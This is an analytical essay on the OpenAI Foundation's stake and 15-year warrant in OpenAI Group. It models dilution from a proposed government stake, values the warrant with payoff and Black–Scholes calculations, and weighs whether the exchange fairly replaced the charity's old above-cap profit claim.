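According to Deutscher, the Financial Times reported on July 2, 2026 that OpenAI executives had suggested to Trump administration officials that the company give the government a 5% stake. OpenAI had first raised the idea with the White House more than a year earlier, and President Trump confirmed the discussions in June, saying that such an arrangement "could be a beautiful thing". The talks were at an early stage. The wider initiative might also give the government 5% of other AI developers, and might need an act of Congress.

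At the March valuation of $852 billion, 5% of the company was worth $42.6 billion. How much the Foundation would lose depends on whether the company would issue new shares or existing owners would hand over some of theirs, which was undecided in the reported talks. The table starts from the Foundation's estimated 22.3% stake after the March round.

| Source of the government's 5% | Foundation's percentage afterward | Cost to the Foundation |
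|---|---|---|
| New shares, given free | 21.2% | $9.5 billion |
| Every owner hands over 5% of its shares | 21.2% | $9.5 billion |
| Owners other than the Foundation hand over shares | 22.3% | None |
| The Foundation alone hands over shares | 17.3% | $42.6 billion |
| New shares, sold to the government at full price | 21.2% | None |

Deutscher writes of "giving" a stake, which makes the last row unlikely. The fourth row also looks unlikely, since the Foundation would part with more than a fifth of its shares, and the attorneys general could go to court if they thought it was misusing charitable assets. The first two rows are the most natural readings of the proposal. Either would cost the Foundation about $14 billion at the November valuation, more than 300 times what it gave in grants in 2025.

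A government stake could also affect control. When U.S. Steel merged with Nippon Steel, the government received a "golden share" that lets it veto certain business decisions, such as closing plants. Deutscher finds it unclear whether officials would want something similar from AI companies. The Foundation must approve in writing any new stock that votes on electing directors, but a veto over particular decisions is a different kind of right. The Foundation could probably block such a veto only if creating it meant changing the charter in a way that disproportionately harmed the Class N stock.

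The first two rows of the table leave the Foundation with the same percentage and the same stake value, but they affect the share price differently. If every owner hands over shares, the number of shares and the price stay the same. If the company issues free new shares equal to 5% of the enlarged total, each existing share loses 5% of its value. The Foundation's warrant depends only on the share price, so free new shares would push that price further from the level at which the warrant begins to pay.

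## How the warrant works and what it may be worth

The warrant's value is more sensitive to OpenAI's share price than that of any other asset the Foundation owns. OpenAI has published only a few sentences about the terms on its website, and they give neither the number of shares nor a price in dollars. These terms still show how the payoff works and how far the share price must rise before the Foundation receives anything. Estimating what the warrant is worth today takes more assumptions, although the Foundation's tax filing for 2025 contains a figure that is probably an official estimate.

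### The published terms

OpenAI has published three terms: the share price must rise more than tenfold, the warrant lasts 15 years, and the Foundation receives more shares the further the price is above the set price "at expiration". OpenAI does not say what price the tenfold rise is measured from. The natural reading is the share price at closing. In that case, the set price would be ten times the closing price or slightly more, and the warrant would expire in October 2040.

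Because the condition applies "at expiration", the Foundation would get nothing if the share price reached 15 times its closing level in 2035 but fell back to eight times by 2040. Not For Private Gain describes a looser condition, a rise of at least ten times "over the next 15 years", which the 2035 peak would meet. OpenAI's wording is the better guide, but only the warrant agreement could settle which condition applies.

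OpenAI also calls the condition a "valuation milestone", although everywhere else it refers to the share price. A test based on the company's total valuation would be easier to pass, because selling new shares also raises the valuation. The calculations below use the share price.

As in the bakery example, the Foundation could pay the set price in cash for every share the warrant covers, or pay nothing and receive only enough shares to equal its profit. OpenAI's description fits the second method. With a cash purchase, the Foundation would receive the same number of shares at 11 times the closing price as at 30 times, so it would not get more equity as the price rose. The cash would also be hard to raise, since shares worth $50 billion at closing would cost it $500 billion.

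### What is still undisclosed

| Undisclosed term | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Number of shares covered | The warrant's value is proportional to it |
| Exact set price | A higher price makes a payoff less likely and smaller |
| How the company measures the price at expiry | One day's price can differ a lot from a monthly average, and an unlisted company would need an appraiser |
| Adjustment for share splits, dividends and dilution | Each can lower the share price without any setback to the business |
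| Treatment in a sale of the company | The warrant could be worth billions or nothing |
| Treatment in a stock market listing | Some private companies' warrants end when the company lists |
| Right to sell the warrant | Without one, the Foundation has to wait until 2040 |

The number of shares is by far the most important missing detail. Not For Private Gain wrote in November 2025 that its overall verdict on the nonprofit's financial stake depended largely on the warrant's economics. thezvi complains of an "unrevealed formula" and also doubts that the company would honor the warrant. Investors have the opposite worry, since any shares the Foundation receives will dilute theirs. In *An Eye on OpenAI*, an analyst note for the data firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) marks the company down on governance partly because investors cannot model that dilution.

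Standard warrant terms probably fill some of the other gaps. Warrants nearly always adjust for share splits, because otherwise a company could wipe out a warrant's value by splitting each share into ten. They usually don't adjust for new shares sold at a fair price, though some protect the holder when a company sells shares below a fair price. This protection would be valuable to the Foundation, given how much money OpenAI still has to raise.

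### The payoff formula

Let *N* be the number of shares the warrant covers, *K* the set price and *S* the share price at expiry. The value of the payoff is:

*N × max(S − K, 0)*

The "max" makes the payoff zero when the share price is below the set price. If the company settles the warrant in shares, it divides that amount by the share price. When *S* is above *K*, the number of shares the Foundation receives is:

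*N × (S − K) ÷ S*

The next table applies this formula to OpenAI, assuming a set price of exactly ten times the closing price. The middle column shows what the Foundation's original $130 billion stake would be worth if it sold no shares.

| Share price in 2040, as a multiple of the closing price | Value of the original stake | Shares received for every 100 the warrant covers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | $1.17 trillion | 0 |
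| 10 | $1.30 trillion | 0 |
| 12 | $1.56 trillion | 17 |
| 15 | $1.95 trillion | 33 |
| 20 | $2.60 trillion | 50 |
| 50 | $6.50 trillion | 80 |

The payoff grows gradually from zero as the share price rises above the set price. The Foundation never receives more than *N* shares, however high the price goes. By the time the warrant pays anything, the Foundation's ordinary stake is already worth more than $1.3 trillion.

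The Foundation also bears part of the warrant's cost, because the new shares dilute its existing ones. If it owns 22% of the company in 2040, 22% of the dilution falls on its stake, so new shares worth $100 billion would make it about $78 billion richer, at the expense of the other owners.

OpenAI says that the stake and the warrant together position the Foundation to be the "single largest long-term beneficiary" of the company's success. This is weak evidence of the warrant's size, because Microsoft's share at closing was only about one percentage point larger than the Foundation's. A warrant covering 2% of the company's closing shares would produce 1% at 20 times the closing price, enough for the Foundation to match Microsoft's share if neither owner bought or sold shares in the meantime.

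### How fast the company has to grow

For the share price to rise tenfold in 15 years, it must grow about 16.6% a year. US stocks have returned roughly 10% a year over the long run with dividends reinvested, and at that rate a share would be worth 4.2 times its starting price after 15 years. At 15% a year, the price would be 8.1 times its starting level, and the warrant would still pay nothing. At 20% a year, the price would be 15.4 times its starting level, and the Foundation would receive 35 shares for every 100 the warrant covers.

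Based on the estimates in the previous section, the share price in November 2026 was 2.1 times its level at closing. To reach the set price, it has to rise to 4.7 times its November 2026 level in just under 14 years, or about 11.8% a year.

The company was worth $500 billion at closing, so a tenfold rise in its share price would make it worth $5 trillion only if the number of shares stayed the same. If the company keeps issuing shares to investors and staff, it will have to be worth more than $5 trillion for the share price to rise tenfold.

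| Growth in the number of shares | Company's valuation when the share price has risen tenfold | Growth in valuation needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5.0 trillion | 16.6% |
| 1% a year | $5.8 trillion | 17.8% |
| 3% a year | $7.8 trillion | 20.1% |
| 5% a year | $10.4 trillion | 22.4% |

For the third row, 1.03 multiplied by itself 15 times is 1.558, and $5 trillion × 1.558 is $7.8 trillion.

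Even the 5% row may look low compared with the company's first year. If the March and November rounds consisted entirely of new shares, they increased the share count by about 18%. At that share count, a tenfold share price would value the company at $5.9 trillion, even if it issued no more shares. If the share count grows 3% a year from here, a tenfold price in 2040 would value it at about $8.9 trillion.

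A mature company worth $7.8 trillion would need about $550 billion of free cash flow a year (the cash left after running costs and investment), which is 11 times OpenAI's annualized revenue in November 2026. This estimate uses the assumptions in Rolfes's valuation of OpenAI, that investors want a return of 10% a year and that cash flow eventually grows 3% a year. A mature company is then worth its next year's free cash flow divided by 7%. The company would need less cash flow if investors in 2040 still expected rapid growth.

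### Valuing the warrant with the Black–Scholes formula

A warrant that would pay nothing today can still be valuable, because the share price has years to rise and the holder can't lose more than the warrant itself. The standard way to value it is the formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973. They showed that an investor who trades a share continuously can copy the payoff of an option (a right to buy the share) with a changing mix of shares and borrowed money, so the option should cost the same as setting up that mix.

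The formula needs the current share price, the set price, the time left, an interest rate and the share's volatility. Volatility measures how much the share's yearly returns vary. Large, established companies often have volatilities of 20% to 30%, while Tesla's has often been around 60%. Writing *S* for today's share price, *T* for the years left, *r* for the interest rate and σ for volatility, the value of a warrant on one share is:

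*S × Φ(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × Φ(d₂)*

where *d₁* = [ln(*S*/*K*) + (*r* + σ²/2) × *T*] ÷ (σ√*T*) and *d₂* = *d₁* − σ√*T*. The symbol Φ stands for the normal distribution's bell curve: Φ(*d*) is the fraction of the area under the curve that lies to the left of *d*.

Suppose the share price is $1, the set price is $10, the warrant has 15 years to run, the interest rate is 4% and volatility is 50%. The calculation then has four steps.

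1. Work out the cost today of paying $10 in 15 years. At 4% interest, that is $10 × e^(−0.6), or $5.49.
2. Work out *d₁* and *d₂*. The spread of possible outcomes, σ√*T*, is 0.5 × √15 = 1.94, which gives *d₁* = 0.09 and *d₂* = −1.85.
3. Look up both values on the bell curve. Φ(*d₂*) is 0.032, the model's probability that the share price ends above $10. Φ(*d₁*) is 0.535, so the shares the holder would buy in those cases are worth 53.5 cents today.
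4. Subtract the expected cost of buying them. $5.49 × 0.032 is about 18 cents, which leaves 36 cents.

At 50% volatility, the right to buy one share is therefore worth about 0.36 of an ordinary share. It is worth this much even though it has only a 3% chance of paying, because in the cases where it does pay, the share price averages about 30 times its starting level.

The 3% figure relies on the option-pricing assumption that shares earn only the interest rate on average, so it is not a forecast. If the share price instead grew by an average of 10% a year, the chance of finishing above the set price would be 7% to 10%, depending on volatility. Starting from the November 2026 share price, the chance would be 12% to 20%.

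| Volatility | Model's probability of a payoff | Value of a warrant on one share, as a fraction of a share | Value if the share price can't rise more than 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.0% | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 3.2% | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 60% | 2.9% | 0.51 | 0.33 |

Volatility affects these estimates more than the other assumptions do. Changing the interest rate by one percentage point changes the middle estimate by less than 0.03. Raising the set price from 10 to 15 times the starting price lowers the middle estimate from 0.36 to 0.29. Dividends reduce the share price, so a dividend of 1% a year lowers the estimate by about as much, unless the agreement compensates the Foundation for dividends.

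The formula also shows how much could depend on the undisclosed sale terms. Suppose another business buys the company in October 2030 for three times the closing share price. If the agreement pays the Foundation only any excess of the sale price over the set price, the Foundation receives nothing. If it pays the Black–Scholes value instead, the Foundation receives about 39% of the sale price for each share covered, assuming 50% volatility. Any sale of the company requires the Foundation's written approval, so the Foundation could bargain over these terms if its directors chose to.

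### Why the formula fits a private company badly

Black and Scholes assumed that investors can buy and sell the share at any moment. OpenAI's shares change hands only in occasional private deals, so investors can't build the portfolio that replicates the option, whose cost is supposed to determine the option's price. The formula's result is better read as a rough appraisal of the warrant than as a price at which the Foundation could sell it.

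Volatility is also difficult to estimate. Listed companies have thousands of daily prices, but OpenAI Group has had only a handful since closing, and people with an interest in the outcome negotiated each of them. An appraiser would usually borrow a figure from similar listed companies. Few of those have been listed for as long as 15 years, and none has an obviously comparable business.

The last column of the table shows a deeper problem with the formula, which sets no limit on growth. Over 15 years, much of the warrant's estimated value comes from outcomes that are hard to believe. At 50% volatility, more than a third of the value comes from cases in which the share price rises more than 100-fold. The company would then be worth more than $50 trillion, well above the annual output of the United States, even if it never issued another share. If the price can't rise more than 100-fold, the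 estimates fall to between 0.19 and 0.33 and are much closer together.

The model also works poorly for someone who believes OpenAI's claims about AGI and thinks the warrant is meant for extreme outcomes. It assumes that the share price moves in many small steps of a steady average size, but if a company is betting on AGI, its share price might make one huge jump, or the company might run out of money. A reader with a definite view would do better to write down a few scenarios for 2040, assign each a probability, and apply the payoff formula to each.

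The warrant is probably worth less to the Foundation than to an outside investor with the same rights. An outside investor could hold it as a small part of a diversified portfolio, but the Foundation has nearly all its wealth in the same company, and the warrant pays only when that wealth has already multiplied. For all these reasons, the lower half of the range, roughly 0.2 to 0.35 of a share, is easier to defend than 0.5.

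### The $26.8 billion in the tax filing

These fractions can't be converted to a dollar value without the number of shares. The closest published figure is in the Foundation's tax filing for 2025, which lists $26.8 billion of rights to the company's shares separately from the $140.2 billion stake.

These rights are probably the warrant. OpenAI has described only two financial interests the Foundation holds in the company, and the filing lists two. The New York Times report excerpted by Slashdot says the 26% stake did not include the rights, and OpenAI also describes the warrant as separate from the stake. A December 2026 report by the Chinese technology site ITHome refers to the Foundation's holdings as equity and warrants, but it draws on the Times report and may be interpreting it. Neither the Slashdot excerpt nor EconoTimes uses the word "warrant".

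If the $26.8 billion is the warrant's value, dividing it by the value of a warrant on one share gives the value of all the shares covered.

| Volatility | Calculation | Value of the shares covered, at the end of 2025 | As a percentage of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $26.8 billion ÷ 0.21 | about $130 billion | 24% |
| 50% | $26.8 billion ÷ 0.36 | about $75 billion | 14% |
| 60% | $26.8 billion ÷ 0.51 | about $53 billion | 10% |

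The $26.8 billion is the only disclosed figure. The percentages use the $539 billion valuation implied by the same filing. The calculation treats the set price as ten times the share price at the end of 2025. The implied share price had risen about 8% since closing, and two months of the term had passed, but allowing for both lowers the results by 4% at most. A discount for the difficulty of selling the warrant would change the results more. If an appraiser took a quarter off the warrant's value for that reason, the warrant covers a third more shares than the table shows.

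The middle row implies a warrant on a little over half as many shares as the Foundation already owns. At 12 times the closing share price, the warrant would pay about $140 billion, and the original stake would be worth $1.56 trillion. At 20 times, the warrant would pay about $700 billion, and the stake would be worth $2.6 trillion. The top row is harder to believe, because a warrant on nearly a quarter of the company would be a heavy burden on the other owners.

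The phrase "rights to about $26.8 billion in OpenAI shares" in the Times report could also mean that the shares covered by the warrant were worth $26.8 billion. The warrant would then cover only about 5% of the company and be worth between $5.5 billion and $13.6 billion. This reading is less likely, because the Foundation's reported total of $167 billion includes the full $26.8 billion, and an owner should not count the full value of shares it may never receive. But the two readings differ so much that a reader should check the filing itself before relying on either.

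The warrant's value should have risen faster than the share price since the filing. The set price is now only 4.7 times the November 2026 share price, and the warrant has almost 14 years left. With those inputs, the formula values a warrant on one share at 0.32, 0.46 or 0.59 of a share for the same three volatilities. If the $26.8 billion was the warrant's value at the end of 2025, it would now be worth roughly $60 billion to $80 billion, adding between a fifth and a third to the $276 billion estimate for the stake.

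### The warrant liability in the leaked accounts

The company's audited accounts for 2025, which leaked in June 2026, also mention a warrant. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports a loss of $41.55 billion from changes in the fair value of "convertible interests and warrant liability". Quartz (2026) reports the same figure and says the Financial Times independently verified the documents.

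A warrant liability is a company's estimate of what it owes the holder of a warrant. When the share price goes up, the company owes more, and it records the increase as a loss even though it has paid no cash. This explains how OpenAI could have an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025 but a net loss of $60.35 billion, before allocating part of it to other owners.

The $41.55 billion is a change in value over a period, and it combines the warrant liability with the convertible interests, which were presumably investors' claims from before the recapitalization. Neither report separates the two amounts or identifies the warrant's holder, so the figure does not show the value of the Foundation's warrant.

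The Foundation's warrant probably accounts for only a small part of the loss, because it existed for just two months of 2025. If it was worth $26.8 billion at the end of the year, the Black–Scholes formula implies that it gained only $2 billion to $3 billion in that time. Most of the $41.55 billion must then have come from the convertible interests or from other warrants.

The liability might not include the Foundation's warrant. Under US accounting rules, a warrant for a fixed number of a company's own shares at a fixed price usually counts as equity, and the company does not revalue it every year. A warrant counts as a liability when its terms are more complicated, for example if the holder can demand cash in some circumstances. If the liability does include the Foundation's warrant, the agreement probably contains such a term. The quickest test would be to check the balance sheet for December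 31, 2025. A warrant liability close to $26.8 billion would suggest that the accounts and the tax filing refer to the same warrant.

### When the terms may become public

The company's plan to list its shares offers the best chance of filling the gaps. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reports that the company confidentially filed a draft registration statement, known as an S-1, in June 2026. A company that files this way must publish the document at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. The exhibits may include the warrant agreement.

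A few days before OpenAI announced the filing, Rolfes predicted that the published version would leave out the number of shares the warrant covers. That would be surprising, because US rules require a company listing its shares for the first time to state how many of them are subject to outstanding options and warrants. OpenAI might combine the Foundation's warrant with others in a single total, but that total would still set an upper limit on *N*.

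Anyone who knew the number of shares and the set price could replace most of the guesswork above with a short calculation. At the November 2026 price, a warrant covering 1% of the company's current shares would be worth about $4 billion at 40% volatility and $7 billion at 60%.

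## Whether the stake and warrant were a fair price for what the charity gave up

In exchange for its stake and warrant, the charity gave up its claim on OpenAI's profits above the caps on investors' returns, and part of its control over the business. Whether the price was fair depends mostly on how high those caps were. The charity probably gave up far more than it received if investors could have taken only a few hundred billion dollars before reaching their caps, but it may have done well if the caps came to several trillion. OpenAI has not published the caps, so outsiders have to rely on news reports and assumptions.

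### The old claim

The news site Semafor reported that Microsoft owned 49% of the operating company, other investors and employees another 49%, and the nonprofit 2% (cited in Carrier Management, November 2023). These were shares of profits that changed as total profits grew. Matt Levine's Money Stuff column *Who Owns OpenAI?* (2024) sets out the profit tiers, using figures from The Wall Street Journal.

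| OpenAI's total profits | Microsoft | Employees and other investors | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $194 million | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Next $17.3 billion | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| From there up to an undisclosed total | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| Everything above that total | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 2% therefore applied to only one tier. It probably dates from 2019, when the nonprofit transferred assets to its new subsidiary. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, explains that the nonprofit received a capped stake equal in value to those assets, in addition to its claim on any remaining profits.

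First-round investors, who put in a little over $100 million under the 100-fold cap, could receive at most a little over $10 billion. Later investors had lower caps. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, reports that Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was "single digits now". It also cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate the caps would double in less than four years and be 15 times as high by 2040. The nonprofit would then receive above-cap profits only if the company grew very fast for a long time.

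### The old claim compared with the stake

Let *C* be the total that investors, employees and the nonprofit's own 2% could take before the caps stopped them, and *V* the value of the whole company. Ignoring the two small lower tiers, the old claim was worth:

- 2% × *V*, if *V* is below *C*
- 2% × *C* + (*V* − *C*), if *V* is above *C*

If the company is worth *V* and the caps total *C*, the new stake is worth 0.26*V*. It equals the old claim when 0.26*V* = *V* − 0.98*C*, which gives *V* = 1.32*C*. The new stake is therefore worth more than the old claim until the company's value reaches about 1.32 times the caps, and less after that.

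Microsoft's cap largely determines *C*, because Microsoft was by far the largest investor. Levine did not know the cap, so he assumed for illustration that Microsoft could earn ten times the $13.75 billion it had invested, which makes *C* about $272 billion. The table applies his method to two other multiples and values the old claim at the company's $500 billion valuation at closing.

| Assumed limit on Microsoft's return | *C* | Old claim at closing | New stake at closing |
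|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times its investment | $131 billion | $371 billion | $130 billion |
| 10 times | $272 billion | $233 billion | $130 billion |
| 20 times | $552 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |

Changing the assumed multiple from 10 to 20 turns a loss of about $100 billion for the charity into a gain of $120 billion. A multiple of 10 would have limited Microsoft to $137.5 billion, close to the value of the stock it received (about $135 billion), which weakly suggests that 10 is about right. But Microsoft was also bargaining over other terms, so the match may be a coincidence. The tiers also date from October 2024 and leave out later investors, whose claims would have raised *C*.

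### Adding the warrant

The warrant pays nothing until 2040, so a comparison that includes it has to use the caps for that year. If the caps started at $272 billion and rose 20% a year for 15 years, they would reach about $4.2 trillion. The next table assumes that the company issues new shares only under the warrant, and that the warrant covers 14% of the company, the middle estimate derived from the Foundation's tax filing.

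| Company's value in 2040 | Old claim, caps still $272 billion | Old claim, caps at $4.2 trillion | Stake alone | Stake and warrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | $65 billion | $65 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $983 billion | $25 billion | $325 billion | $325 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.73 trillion | $0.88 trillion | $1.30 trillion | $1.30 trillion |
| $6 trillion | $5.73 trillion | $1.88 trillion | $1.56 trillion | $1.65 trillion |
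| $10 trillion | $9.73 trillion | $5.88 trillion | $2.60 trillion | $3.05 trillion |

If the caps are fixed at $272 billion, the old claim is worth more than the stake once the company's value passes $360 billion, which it had already done by closing. If the caps are $4.2 trillion, the company's value would have to pass about $5.6 trillion, slightly above the level at which the warrant starts to pay.

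The warrant barely changes either break-even point, and it replaces only part of the profits above the caps that the charity gave up. For each extra dollar of company value above $5 trillion, the Foundation gets about 35 cents from the stake and warrant combined, whereas the old claim would have paid the full dollar once the company had passed the caps.

The warrant may be worth more than the payoff formula used here implies. In Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, the journalist Garrison Lovely cites a report in The Information that the Foundation could receive shares worth "hundreds of billions of dollars" if the company reaches a $5 trillion valuation. Under the formula, the warrant would be worth almost nothing at that valuation. Either The Information's source, a person involved in the restructuring talks, was speaking loosely, or the warrant delivers a block of shares as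 soon as the price passes the threshold. If that block were worth $500 billion, the Foundation would hold $1.8 trillion in total. That is about twice what the old claim would be worth with caps of $4.2 trillion, but well under half of what it would be worth with caps of $272 billion.

### Why the spread of outcomes matters

In October 2025 nobody knew what the company would eventually be worth, and a claim on everything above a cap gets most of its value from the best outcomes. Suppose the company had a one in ten chance of being worth $5 trillion and would otherwise be worthless. Its average value would be $500 billion, the same as the valuation at closing, and the stake would be worth $130 billion on average. With caps of $552 billion, the old claim would be worth $446 billion on average, compared with $10 billion in the earlier table. With caps of $4.2 trillion, it would be worth $88 billion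 on average, less than the stake.

Setting a fair price therefore required a forecast with probabilities, and the parties had reasons to prefer different forecasts. Levine pointed out that Microsoft's bankers would want to forecast modest profits, because Microsoft's share under the old tiers was largest when profits were modest. The nonprofit stood to gain from a forecast of enormous profits, which OpenAI had been making in public since 2019.

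thezvi estimates that the charity lost more than $250 billion and sees a plausible case for over $500 billion. The higher figure does not fit the valuation at closing. As thezvi acknowledged in a correction, the $500 billion covered every claim on OpenAI, including the nonprofit's, so a charity that received $130 billion of it could have lost at most $370 billion. A loss above $500 billion requires a higher valuation, such as the $1 trillion then under discussion for a stock market listing. A loss of $250 billion requires the old claim to have been worth 76% of the company, which is possible if the caps were low or the outcomes widely spread. But thezvi's argument treats the $272 billion as Levine's estimate of the cap, when Levine had offered it only as an illustration.

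Lovely describes a much larger possible loss, based on the economist Anton Korinek's work on what AGI could be worth. In that scenario OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion, nearly all of which would have gone to the nonprofit. thezvi calls the calculation "deeply silly", partly because each dollar would be worth less if profits were that large, but still expects most of OpenAI's potential profits to come from futures in which they exceed $1 trillion.

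### From $30 billion to $130 billion

The reported price changed several times in a year, as did what the nonprofit would give up in return. *The Mask Comes Off*, an earlier post by thezvi, quotes a late 2024 report in The Information that the nonprofit would get at least 25% of the new company, worth at least $37.5 billion. By January 2025 the reported figure was about $30 billion. Under the plan at that time, the nonprofit would have lost both control of the business and its claim on profits above the cap.

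In February, Musk bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, which would have given him both its control of the company and its claim on profits. OpenAI's lawyers called the bid a sham and argued that it was irrelevant because the nonprofit would keep control under the revised plan. They are right that a price for the whole nonprofit can't be compared directly with a price for its profit claim. But under the January plan the nonprofit would have given up both, and if the bid was genuine, a buyer was willing to pay three times as much for them.

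On September 11, *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) put the new stake at more than $100 billion, this time with the nonprofit keeping control. The stake was worth $130 billion at closing.

The price more than quadrupled between January and October. Lovely, who had predicted tens of billions, attributes the higher figure entirely to the company's rising valuation. That fits the 25% stake reported in late 2024, because the nonprofit's percentage barely changed after that, but it does not fit the January figure of $30 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that this was 9% of the company at the $340 billion valuation OpenAI was seeking, or 19% at the $157 billion valuation of its previous funding round. Those percentages would have been worth only $44 billion to $96 billion at closing, so the nonprofit also got better terms.

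### What the lost control was worth

Buyers usually pay extra per share, called a control premium, when a purchase gives them control of a company. According to Lovely, thezvi thinks the premium alone should have entitled the nonprofit to between 20% and 40% of the new company, or $100 billion to $200 billion at closing. On that view, the 26% stake paid the nonprofit for control but gave it almost nothing for the above-cap profits.

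This counts too much, because the Foundation kept a large part of its control and needed no payment for powers it did not give up. Besides direct management of the business, it lost what Not For Private Gain describes as the right to govern AGI once OpenAI develops it. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI at all if that was better for humanity. Tyler Whitmer calls the loss of that right "poignant" in his 80,000 Hours interview. There is no comparable sale from which to estimate the right's price. Not For Private Gain's 2025 letter opposing the plan to remove nonprofit control has a section headed "No sale price can compensate for loss of control".

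The control the charity kept is also hard to value. Robert Bartlett, a professor of law and business at Stanford, calls it unusual for a minority owner to have this kind of oversight. He says in LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* that the oversight's significance will depend on who sits on the safety committee, how active they are and their ties to OpenAI.

The Foundation also received a right to free access to the company's resources, which none of the valuations include. Paragraph 13 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees at no charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. This access could be worth a great deal to a charity working on AI safety or medical research, but only if its directors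 are willing to make expensive requests of a company that most of them also help to run.

### Whether the company could have grown with the caps

The comparison so far assumes that the company would have been worth the same with the caps in place. OpenAI disputes that. Its lawyers told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to invest in recent funding rounds because of the old structure, and that those who did invest had made their funding conditional on changing it.

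If the old structure reduced the company's value, both sides could gain from an exchange. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* gives the example of a company worth $30 billion under awkward nonprofit governance and $100 billion without it. A nonprofit that swaps the whole $30 billion company for 40% of the $100 billion one gains $10 billion.

The same reasoning gives a rough test for the actual exchange. The Foundation's stake was worth about $276 billion at the November 2026 valuation. If the caps totaled $272 billion, the old claim would be worth that much at a company value of $543 billion. The exchange has then left the Foundation better off so far only if the company would have been worth less than $543 billion with the caps in place, which is less than half its November valuation. Including the warrant at its estimated value raises the threshold to a little over $600 billion.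 New investors would presumably have wanted capped claims of their own, which would raise it further.

Commentators disagree about whether the caps hindered fundraising. Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that a limit of 100 times an investor's money "does not really constrain" a company's fundraising. He is probably right about a 100-fold cap, but later investors had much lower ones. thezvi makes a stronger argument that, even if new investors needed uncapped shares, OpenAI did not have to remove the caps on money it had already raised. Levine also thought OpenAI could become a for-profit company without converting Microsoft's claim, although he thought leaving the claim in place would make new shares hard to value and therefore hard to sell.

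Microsoft could also block the restructuring, which gave it a strong bargaining position. OpenAI may have had no realistic way to get Microsoft's consent without lifting the cap on Microsoft's returns. That would explain why the charity accepted the exchange, but the charity still bore part of the cost of that consent.

Caps cost investors nothing unless the company does extremely well, so Lovely also infers that investors would not have pushed to remove them without seeing a real chance of reaching them. Investors had a simpler reason to want ordinary stock too, since it is easier to value and sell. Still, if they saw a significant chance of passing the caps, the nonprofit's old claim also had significant value.

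### OpenAI's case for the price

OpenAI had promised an independent valuation of the nonprofit's shares, but the valuation its lawyers described to Bonta in May 2025 dated from 2019. It covered the assets transferred that year and does not show what above-cap profits were worth six years later. OpenAI had also hired Goldman Sachs, but to negotiate with Microsoft over Microsoft's share.

The nonprofit's board approved the exchange unanimously, according to thezvi. The directors had a legal duty to the charity and presumably saw the caps and the warrant's terms, so their approval is some evidence that the price was fair. That evidence is weaker because most of them also joined the new company's board. Lovely cites the OpenAI Files, a project by two watchdog groups, which documents that three directors run businesses that are customers of OpenAI or could benefit from its growth. Those three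 and Altman make up half of the new company's eight directors.

Taylor's main argument is about timing. At closing he wrote that the nonprofit "now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The old claim would have paid nothing beyond its 2% until investors had received all they were due, which could have taken decades. If money can do most to make AGI safe before it arrives, a smaller sum now might be better than a much larger one later.

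The argument has merit, but it does not establish what the price should have been. At a 10% annual return, a dollar in 2025 grows to about $4.20 by 2040, so avoiding a 15-year wait would justify accepting roughly a quarter of the later sum. In the table above, with the company worth $5 trillion and caps still at $272 billion, the stake is worth slightly more than a quarter of the old claim, but both are valued in 2040, so the stake's value already includes 15 years of growth. To benefit from getting resources earlier, the Foundation has to sell shares earlier, and it then gives up any later growth on those shares.

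### The attorneys general's reviews

California did not make its own public finding that the price was fair. Under paragraph 22 of the memorandum, Bonta relied on OpenAI's representations when he agreed not to object. One of these was that the recapitalization was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Under paragraph 28, he relied "expressly and solely" on information that OpenAI had provided and asserted was accurate. The "fair or reasonable" test is also weak, because terms can meet it without being both.

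Delaware seems to have examined the price more closely. The Delaware Department of Justice lists fair financial treatment of the nonprofit among the three aims of its review. Moelis, Attorney General Jennings's financial advisor, had no stake in the company's success and may have seen the undisclosed terms. Delaware's decision not to object is therefore probably the best outside evidence that the price was defensible. But Jennings's announcement contains no valuation and no conclusion from Moelis, and she could have decided not to sue without thinking the price was the best available.

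Not For Private Gain proposes a more demanding test, which compares the combined value of the stake and warrant with the expected value of the charity's old claim, based on the financial projections OpenAI gave its investors. It says the exchange is unlikely to pass, but that nobody can fully assess it without the caps and the warrant's terms. This is the right test because it would value the charity's claim using the same forecasts OpenAI used to sell shares. Outsiders could apply it if OpenAI published a schedule of the caps, the warrant agreement and the projections.

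### The demand for an independent charity

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofits, wanted the attorneys general to make OpenAI transfer the charitable assets to an independent nonprofit. It cited the precedent of Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. In April 2025, nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations also petitioned Bonta to have the assets properly valued and distributed to charities with no ties to OpenAI. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, Public Citizen later urged them to reject the $100 billion stake.

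OpenAI's lawyers replied that the health care precedents did not apply. They argued that the nonprofit was not converting into a business or giving up control, and that the earlier cases had relied on a California statute about health facilities. They compared OpenAI to Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation owns the company that makes the Firefox browser.

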